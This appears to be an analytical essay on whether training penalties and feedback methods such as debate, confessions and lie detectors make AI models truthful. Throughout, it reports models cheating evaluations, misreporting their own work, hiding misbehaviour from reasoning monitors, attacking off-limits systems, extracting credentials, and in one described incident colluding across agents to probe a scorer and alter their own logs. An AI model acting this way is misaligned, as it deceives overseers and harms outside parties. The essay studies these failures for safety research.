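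That is a very small remainder, so the repair seems to have mostly worked. The results were much worse when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned under normal conditions, but 25% were misaligned when the prompt asked for Python formatting. With only 20% insecure code, the figure for Python-formatted prompts was still 22.3%. Real training data is usually a mixture, so a model could pick up a bad habit from one part of it and show the habit only when a prompt resembles that part.

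The same kind of conditional behaviour can survive attempts to remove it. In a 2024 study cited by Dubiński and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger. The behaviour sometimes persisted through further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, their study shows that penalties can fail to remove it, but not how often ordinary training creates such behaviour.

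None of these models needed to plan or to understand that it was being tested. A model that has learned to misbehave only on a certain kind of prompt will pass any test that doesn't use that kind of prompt. In that case the sceptics' prediction comes true, but for a more ordinary reason than the one Cotra gives.

### Permission instead of a penalty

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means disobeying anyone, so the reward should not strengthen a general tendency to break rules. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

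Permission to cheat can also confine the cheating to prompts that give that permission. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that learned to exploit a loophole almost 100% of the time when their training prompts contained an added instruction. The models almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed the instruction.

But the habit remains tied to the instruction, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it can come back. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 21.6% when the false training answers came from another model instead of GPT-4.1 itself.

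Other prompts can trigger the behaviour too. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of examples that taught it to adopt the persona of Hitler. They tried to make the examples harmless by adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with that one. Some also did when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A developer who didn't know how the model had been inoculated would be unlikely to guess which prompts to test.

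These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned in writing as they did so. Dubiński and colleagues found that both reduce the problem. After DeepSeek V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, 18.4% of its own answers were misaligned under the original prompt, compared with 3.1% in a similar experiment where the training data included the reasoning behind the answers. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain how much risk remains in a production model.

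Telling a model that it may use a learned exploit can stop the exploit from leading to worse behaviour, but the exploit is still rewarded. If raters prefer a false answer, permission to give that answer does not increase the reward for the true one.

### Following one model through its repairs

Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly o3's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, but only before safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3's behaviour before and after alignment training, but couldn't tell why it had improved. A better experiment would combine these approaches. Researchers would save a model after each round of training against dishonesty, give two copies of each saved version opposite beliefs about the grader, and measure how often each copy was dishonest and how much the two differed.

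If dishonesty and the grader gap both fell with each round, the optimists would have good evidence that penalties change what a model is trying to do. If dishonesty fell on ordinary tests but the gap stayed large, the penalties would mainly have taught the model what its grader rewards. The researchers would need to include tasks unlike those in the repair training, and some that the model had good reason to think nobody would grade. They would also have to confirm that each copy still believed the documents when it acted, because a model that had forgotten them would show no gap, however strongly it sought reward.

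## What successive released models show

Companies rarely publish results for every saved version of a model, but they publish test results with each release. Optimists expect dishonesty and cheating to decline from one release to the next, even on tests that developers did not use to guide their fixes. Sceptics expect a decline mainly on the tests developers know about, and expect similar faults to appear in new settings or become harder to detect.

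### What makes two releases comparable

Researchers comparing two models have to give both the same test, because even a small change to it can shift the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round a blocked command in 5% of runs. After OpenAI slightly updated the test, it did so in 7.3%.

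The tasks also need to be about equally hard for both models, since models often cheat when they can't solve a task honestly. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of the tasks it can't solve and on none of the others. If it can't solve half the tasks in a test, it cheats on 10% of them. A successor with the same tendency that can't solve a quarter of the tasks will cheat on only 5%. Researchers can avoid this distortion by giving stronger models harder tasks, or by including some that no model can solve.

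Greater ability can make a model look worse, too. On one of the updated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack an off-limits system in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. The less capable GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. Sol's rate is about three times Luna's if researchers count attempts, but more than five times Luna's if they count successes.

Finally, a newer model may behave better in tests only because it recognises more of them as tests. Testers who rely on a model's written reasoning to find misbehaviour will also find less misbehaviour in a model that writes down less of what it is doing.

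### Little change between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI compared five models on its cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of text. Each task has rules about what the model may attack and how. AISI counted it as cheating if a model broke those rules or went outside the task to reach its goal. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. Another language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat.

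UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs, and that more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
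| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure is 67 of 475 runs. With that many runs, chance could move a rate by about three percentage points in either direction. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the three OpenAI results are consistent with no change. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to explain by chance, and fits AISI's view that training methods strongly affect cheating. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because the model that flagged attempts probably missed some.

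The tested models' accounts of their own behavior were also unreliable. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently report it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may have been honest mistakes, since the models often described what they had done as allowed. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. In 40% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its reasoning gave no sign of a prohibited action. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to reason in writing, wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead.

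METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating affected METR's estimate of Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. If METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the figure was more than 270 hours. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

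In AISI's results, Sol's cheating rate falls between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so Sol doesn't stand out in this way. The tasks were different, and METR thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat. A cheating rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Neither set of results is evidence that cheating was declining across these releases.

METR nevertheless found some reassurance in the fact that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. The reported incidents included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR added that it might become *more* worried if future models had far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the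 right to review METR's account before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. Ajeya Cotra and another METR staff member, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

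METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

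The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. They put a lot of work into making it look as if they had, including researching how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

This is a striking case of reward-seeking. Agents that were only repeating tricks rewarded in training would have had little reason to study the scorer or guard against a check that did not exist. The behaviour also fits the sceptics' prediction that a model will put effort into appearing to have done what its grader wants. But the tasks were unusually difficult, and many were impossible, so the case gives little idea of how often models behave like this in ordinary work. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and warn that these agents were often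 unreliable.

According to The Decoder, METR later said a fuller investigation should examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Without those answers, it is hard to know whether a later improvement comes from removing the causes or from training against their most visible effects.

### A large improvement in GPT-6 Astra

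OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident. OpenAI says that it used the time to improve isolation and monitoring and to strengthen alignment training. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, with results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. Where OpenAI varied how long the models could reason, these are the rates at the highest setting:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
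|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a block by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful, unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Two other tests directly concern truthfulness. In the first, the models worked on coding tasks chosen to tempt them into dishonesty. Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something it had not. In the second, the models answered questions that called for a web search when the search tool was unavailable. On the updated version, Sol did not mention that the tool was unavailable in 77.8% of its final answers, compared with 1.6% for Astra. OpenAI also found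 that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations where users had complained about errors by earlier models.

This is better evidence than a fall in scores on tests that developers had trained against. OpenAI built the tests with the safety reviewer and the warnings after Astra had finished training. It designed the off-limits system test in response to the Hugging Face incident, but says it did not create training tasks to match it. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the effect seems to have carried over to these tests. Astra solved only 1.3% of the hacking problems, so an ability to solve them honestly does not explain why it avoided cheating.

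OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each write a replacement. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 73 of Sol's replacements and 34 of Astra's. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. However, OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Some of the drop could therefore be because Astra's reasoning reveals less, not because Astra misbehaves less. That explanation does not apply to tests that count visible actions, such as attacks on the off-limits system.

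Test awareness is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. In the simulated coding tasks, the possibility of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned that possibility, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Apollo Research had a similar problem with its tests of Astra. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed that it knew it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

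UK AISI found a serious fault that OpenAI's own tests had not shown. It gave Astra hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked unrelated outside software projects, sometimes inventing identities to win the trust of their developers. When AISI explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside projects in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra had often worked out the limits of its task before crossing them. It had also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

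OpenAI gives no rate for Sol on this test, so the result doesn't show whether Astra was better or worse than its predecessor. But Astra's good results on OpenAI's own tests did not rule out serious misbehaviour on an unfamiliar one.

In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received fewer flags than Sol for deception, hidden uncertainty and reward hacking, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

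### Do repairs carry over to new tests?

OpenAI changed many things between Sol and Astra, so it is hard to tell which repairs worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied repairs under more controlled conditions in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

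For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received the model's scores on three to five tests. It could see how the other agents' methods had scored and build on them. It could not see the test questions, copy answers from a stronger model or use a method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

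The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 70%, for example, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across all the tests for a fault. A method that closes 40%, 30% and 20% of the gap on three tests scores about 29% overall, but one that closes 40%, 30% and 0% scores zero. This gave the agents a strong reason to look for a fix that worked on every test.

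For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on an extra test that the agents had not seen or been told about. The improvement persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The repaired models also did better in nearly every automated audit, in conversations of up to five turns. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the repair did not carry over to other tests.

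That last result partly supports both sides. A developer who trains against one measure of honesty should expect the model to improve on that measure and perhaps little else. Training against several different measures is much more likely to change the behaviour itself, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure.

The repairs were also far from complete. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Each winning method was the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score on the tests used to choose it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would normally go through before its next release.

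In a smaller experiment, they tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable by one general index, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% for alignment on an automated audit, close to the released model's 72%. This time the agent used the audit to guide its repairs, so the result does not show whether the repairs would hold on a different test. The researchers also had to reject any repair that made another of the ten faults significantly worse, because fixing one fault can worsen another.

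Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a banned plan so that an automatic reviewer would approve it.

If agents can repair known faults for roughly $4 an hour, developers could run many more rounds of repair than they do now. The limit is likely to be faults that nobody has a test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgement, and that automated work on such problems may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not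 extend to such work.

### The model OpenAI did not release

The improvement in Astra did not carry over to the next version. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some of them, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

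OpenAI has not published rates for these faults, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the setback was. One possible cause is a conflict between two training goals. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. If training rewards finished work more reliably than it penalises overstepping, a model can get better at finishing tasks while getting worse at staying within its limits.

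OpenAI plans to look for the cause and keep using the same underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, the same process whose effect on truthfulness is in dispute. If the next release does better, it will matter a great deal whether it also improves on tests that OpenAI did not use during the repair.

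The decision supports the optimists' claim that developers can catch faults between releases. OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update after the public had started using it, but this time it stopped the release because of its own tests. The decision also means that a record of released models alone would give too favourable an impression, because it would include Astra's improvement and leave out the decline that followed, even though both came from the same company's training within a few weeks.

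### Decline, plateau or new exploits?

I think the evidence best fits real but unreliable improvement. On AISI's tests, cheating was roughly level across three OpenAI releases. On OpenAI's tests, it then fell sharply in Astra, but OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 suggests that deception rose again. Results on Anthropic's audits improved during 2025, as Leike described, yet both Claude models that AISI tested in 2026 still tried to cheat. We would not see this pattern if cheating were declining steadily or if every repair failed.

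The evidence that new exploits are replacing old ones is weaker. Astra's credential searches and its attacks on outside projects fit that description, but nobody has shown that training against one form of cheating caused another. AISI's test was also new, so it may have uncovered an old fault.

Most of the good news comes from companies testing their own models. OpenAI produced nearly all the comparisons between Sol and Astra, and Anthropic ran and judged the audits Leike cites. Outside testers found more persistent problems or, in Apollo's case, declined to draw a conclusion from good results. The companies' figures may still be right. OpenAI published several results that reflect badly on Astra, including its less informative reasoning, and outside testers often choose situations in which they expect a model to fail. But a company usually knows its own tests while deciding how to train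 the next model, and it can choose to release the version that scores best on them.

An outside institute could settle much of this by keeping a private set of tasks, some of them impossible, and running it on every major model, including those that companies decide not to release. It would count attempted actions as well as successful ones, and add a new kind of task each time. If misbehaviour fell on the old tasks and also started lower on each new kind, that would be strong evidence for the optimists' view that repairs carry over. If it started just as high on every new kind despite falling on the old tasks, the sceptics would be right that developers are mostly removing the faults they know how to find. A model that could recognise all the tests would still pass them, and METR argues that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

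## Whether better feedback makes truthfulness the winning strategy

In the ten-round example, true answers recovered once the raters got better at spotting convincing falsehoods. Several proposals are meant to produce that improvement by changing who gives the feedback or what earns the reward. Optimists expect at least one of them to keep true answers better rewarded than convincing falsehoods as models improve, while sceptics expect each to work only until the model becomes more capable than whatever supplies the feedback.

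### Paying a second model to find the fault

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The argument that debate rewards honesty assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, a model that lies makes it easy for its opponent to win. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, both would argue honestly.

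In the ten-round example, suppose a critic speaks before the raters decide, and talks them out of half their approvals of convincing falsehoods and a tenth of their approvals of true answers. They now approve 40% of the falsehoods instead of 80%, and 63% of the true answers instead of 70%. After ten rounds, convincing falsehoods make up about 0.2% of answers, compared with 39% without the critic. But the critic earns a reward for any rejection, deserved or not. If it learns to talk raters out of more than about 43% of their approvals of true answers, they will again approve convincing falsehoods more often than true answers.

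Much of the theory concerns how an honest debater could lose. Defending the truth might take far more computation than attacking it, or a dishonest debater might build an *obfuscated argument*, which is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate formats designed to deal with both problems. A dishonest debater can also exploit a judge's systematic errors.

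### How people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the wider subject.

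Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read the debates. In a comparison group, a single copy of the model argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing after reading would have scored 50%, almost nine points above the starting accuracy.

Judges were more reliable when they were confident. In the debate data that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could train only on these high-confidence verdicts, but would have to discard 72% of the data. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further gain.

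Language models gained less from reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma 3 model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models usually answered correctly without the debates, so debate could raise their accuracy only a little.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway a judge. They generated debates about who was guilty in a detective story, then rewrote the speeches of one side, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The rewrites added jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or exploited people's attachment to the first thing they hear. Among 369 participants, the rewrites shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

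This is good evidence that style affects verdicts, but weaker evidence that liars would win. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language-model judges, so the effect of a typical rewrite may be smaller. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond by pointing out a fallacy. In debate training both sides could learn the same tricks, and rhetoric would favour falsehood only if liars gained more from it than honest debaters did.

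### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In older experiments, debate mostly helped judges who could not see the source text, because debaters could quote the relevant passage to them. Debate would therefore suit the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' study. Elasky and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and must decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and compared debate with having the stronger model defend its answer unopposed.

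A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested. The gain was 14 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more right ones. Debate needs to produce this pattern for truthfulness to be the winning strategy.

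The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that a judge needs a minimum level of capability to benefit from the critic. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate this explanation from the simpler one that more capable models do everything better.

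### Training models to debate

An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained against each other. Training a single model to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate under much stronger optimisation. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on hard maths problems, with a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the judge. The trained model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes approved it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

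Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy started to fall. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver took longer to reach its best accuracy but then stayed close to it.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
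|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The two-point difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a training method that does no harm past the peak is very useful. This stability is the best evidence so far that a change in feedback can prevent overoptimisation when the judge is weaker than the policy.

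The critic did not become honest, however. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came from rejections, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though it also leaves a critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think a policy trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction like this. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

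When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from such replies, but they had not trained their models against each other, and those models had less practice at misleading the judge.

Another of their experiments suggests that the judge can limit what debate achieves. When they rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. A critic trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore recognise many mistakes that it struggled to get the judge to accept.

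One finding counts against the idea that honesty is simpler to learn. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the solver's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill it learned from the automatic check. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas each maths problem needs different knowledge. If so, a policy can learn to persuade a flawed judge from relatively few examples.

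### Training for answers that are easy to check

A related method is meant to make the answers themselves easier to judge. In *prover-verifier* training, developed by Kirchner and colleagues in 2024, researchers alternate between training a small verifier and training larger models, called provers, to convince it. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a misleading prover for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, using problems with known answers.

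Truthfulness should be the winning strategy because the misleading prover keeps giving the verifier examples of the errors it currently misses. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from convincing wrong ones. Although the helpful prover must be correct to earn its reward, Elasky and colleagues describe the method as aimed more at reasoning that is easy to follow than at true conclusions. Clearer reasoning would help with tangled programs like those in Wen and colleagues' study.

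Kenton and colleagues tried to make solutions tidier by having the solver write short numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one also worsened results, which is a concern for RLHF because it relies on such comparisons.

Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers, at least for the verifier. Developers who use it on questions nobody can answer have to hope that what the verifier learned on solved problems still applies.

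### A separate reward for admitting faults

In December 2025 OpenAI proposed having a model write a *confession* after its answer, a report on whether it had followed its instructions or cut corners. A grader scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A small calculation shows why the rewards are separated. Suppose a model has taken a shortcut that the grader catches with probability p. Compared with honest work, the shortcut earns g more if the grader misses it and c less if the grader catches it. If there is only one reward, admitting the shortcut always lowers the model's reward by c. Staying silent gives an expected reward that is higher by (1 − p) × (g + c), so the model does better by staying silent unless the grader is certain to catch the shortcut.

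Suppose the reward for the answer is already fixed, and a confession that the grader accepts as honest earns a separate reward, h. Admitting the shortcut earns h, while denying it earns (1 − p) × h on average. Admitting it therefore earns p × h more, which is positive even when the grader catches only one fault in a hundred. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for penalties, where lying earned more on average whenever the chance of being caught fell below g / (g + c).

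When the grader has no chance of finding a fault, admitting it and denying it earn the same reward. The grader must also reject false confessions, or a model could earn h by admitting to everything. The model also has to know about the fault, because a model unaware of its mistake will give an honest but incorrect confession.

The confession reward does not discourage the shortcut, so users could still receive a false answer. Developers who learn about a fault from a confession will want to train it out. If they do so by lowering the reward for answers that the model has confessed to, the model will again lose reward by confessing in the next round. To avoid this, they would need to find the fault another way, or use confessions only to decide what new training data to collect.

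In UK AISI's tests, models often failed to report their own cheating when asked, which suggests that they do not reliably confess by default. The most useful evidence about confession training would be how often models admit faults that the grader had almost no chance of finding. A high rate would suggest a general habit of honesty, because the reward alone would not explain it.

### Putting a lie detector in the training signal

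If a model internally represents what is true, a detector that reads its internal activity might catch lies that raters miss. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when such a detector helps label the training data. They built 65,000 example conversations, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. In one, a chief financial officer asks about rumoured problems with an app, and the false answer conceals that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

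The detector was a simple classifier trained on 5% of the examples. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, and preferred the truth 88% of the time when the detector flagged it. These rates correspond to rewards of 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie.

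With those rewards, the earlier formula implies that lying raises the expected reward only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. Yet policies lied in more than 85% of their answers after training with detectors that caught 60–70% of the lies in the data. The formula assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. A policy that generates its own answers during training can learn which lies get the higher reward, so the detector's average success rate on the lies in the data no longer applies.

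Under better conditions, most answers were truthful:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught in the data | KL penalty | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers | 57% | Standard | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers | 95% | Standard | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers | About 68% | Weak | Up to 95% |
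| Reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers | About 68% | Strong | As low as 25% |
| Direct training on stored pairs of answers | 82% | Standard | 15% |

The KL penalty helped because the starting model was already fairly honest, and the penalty kept the policy close to it. The penalty would also preserve the habits of a dishonest starting model. Training on stored pairs was safer because the policy could not generate new answers and be reinforced for the ones that scored well. But a developer who follows Cundy and Gleave's recommendation to use this method gives up some of the main remedy for a faulty reward model, which is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers.

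The policies in these experiments were also honest partly because the reward model had not fully learned what raters preferred. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the reward model saw few lies that the detector had missed and apparently did not learn that raters preferred them. With the same detector, policies trained with a more accurate reward model generally lied more. This supports the sceptics' argument that predicting flawed raters more accurately can make a policy less truthful.

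Cundy and Gleave recommend using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and keeping another monitor out of training to check the result. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on one dataset, with a fixed rule in place of real raters. Lies might be easier to detect in larger models, because detectors that read internal activity tend to become more accurate as models grow. But larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected.

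### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

*Peer prediction* methods reward people for honest reports by comparing each report with other people's rather than with the facts. In one such method, Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004), each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this method as a training reward. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a predicted percentage of "true" answers. The reward for a response has two parts:

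information score = log(actual share giving this answer / share the group predicted)

prediction score = 0 if the response predicted the shares exactly, and less the further off it was

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the predictions, so very low predictions pull it down strongly.

Suppose a user wrongly insists that a statement is true. Without the user's pressure, 70% of the responses would conclude that it is false and 30% that it is true. Each response also predicts how the group will answer, using its own conclusion as some evidence about the others. Those that conclude "false" predict that 70% of the group will answer "false", and those that conclude "true" predict only 40%. The geometric mean of these predictions across all responses is 59%. If every response reports its own conclusion, the answer "false" scores log(0.70 / 0.59), or about +0.17. The same kind of average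 for "true" is 37%, so that answer scores log(0.30 / 0.37), or about −0.21. A response that has concluded "false" but answers "true" to agree with the user therefore scores about 0.38 lower, even though nobody has told the grader which answer is correct.

The method depends on good predictions. Suppose pressure from the user leads 60% of responses to answer "true", but every response predicts that only 40% will. Agreeing with the user is then surprisingly common and earns +0.41, while "false" earns −0.41. The prediction score is supposed to correct this by rewarding responses that accurately predict how many will agree with the user.

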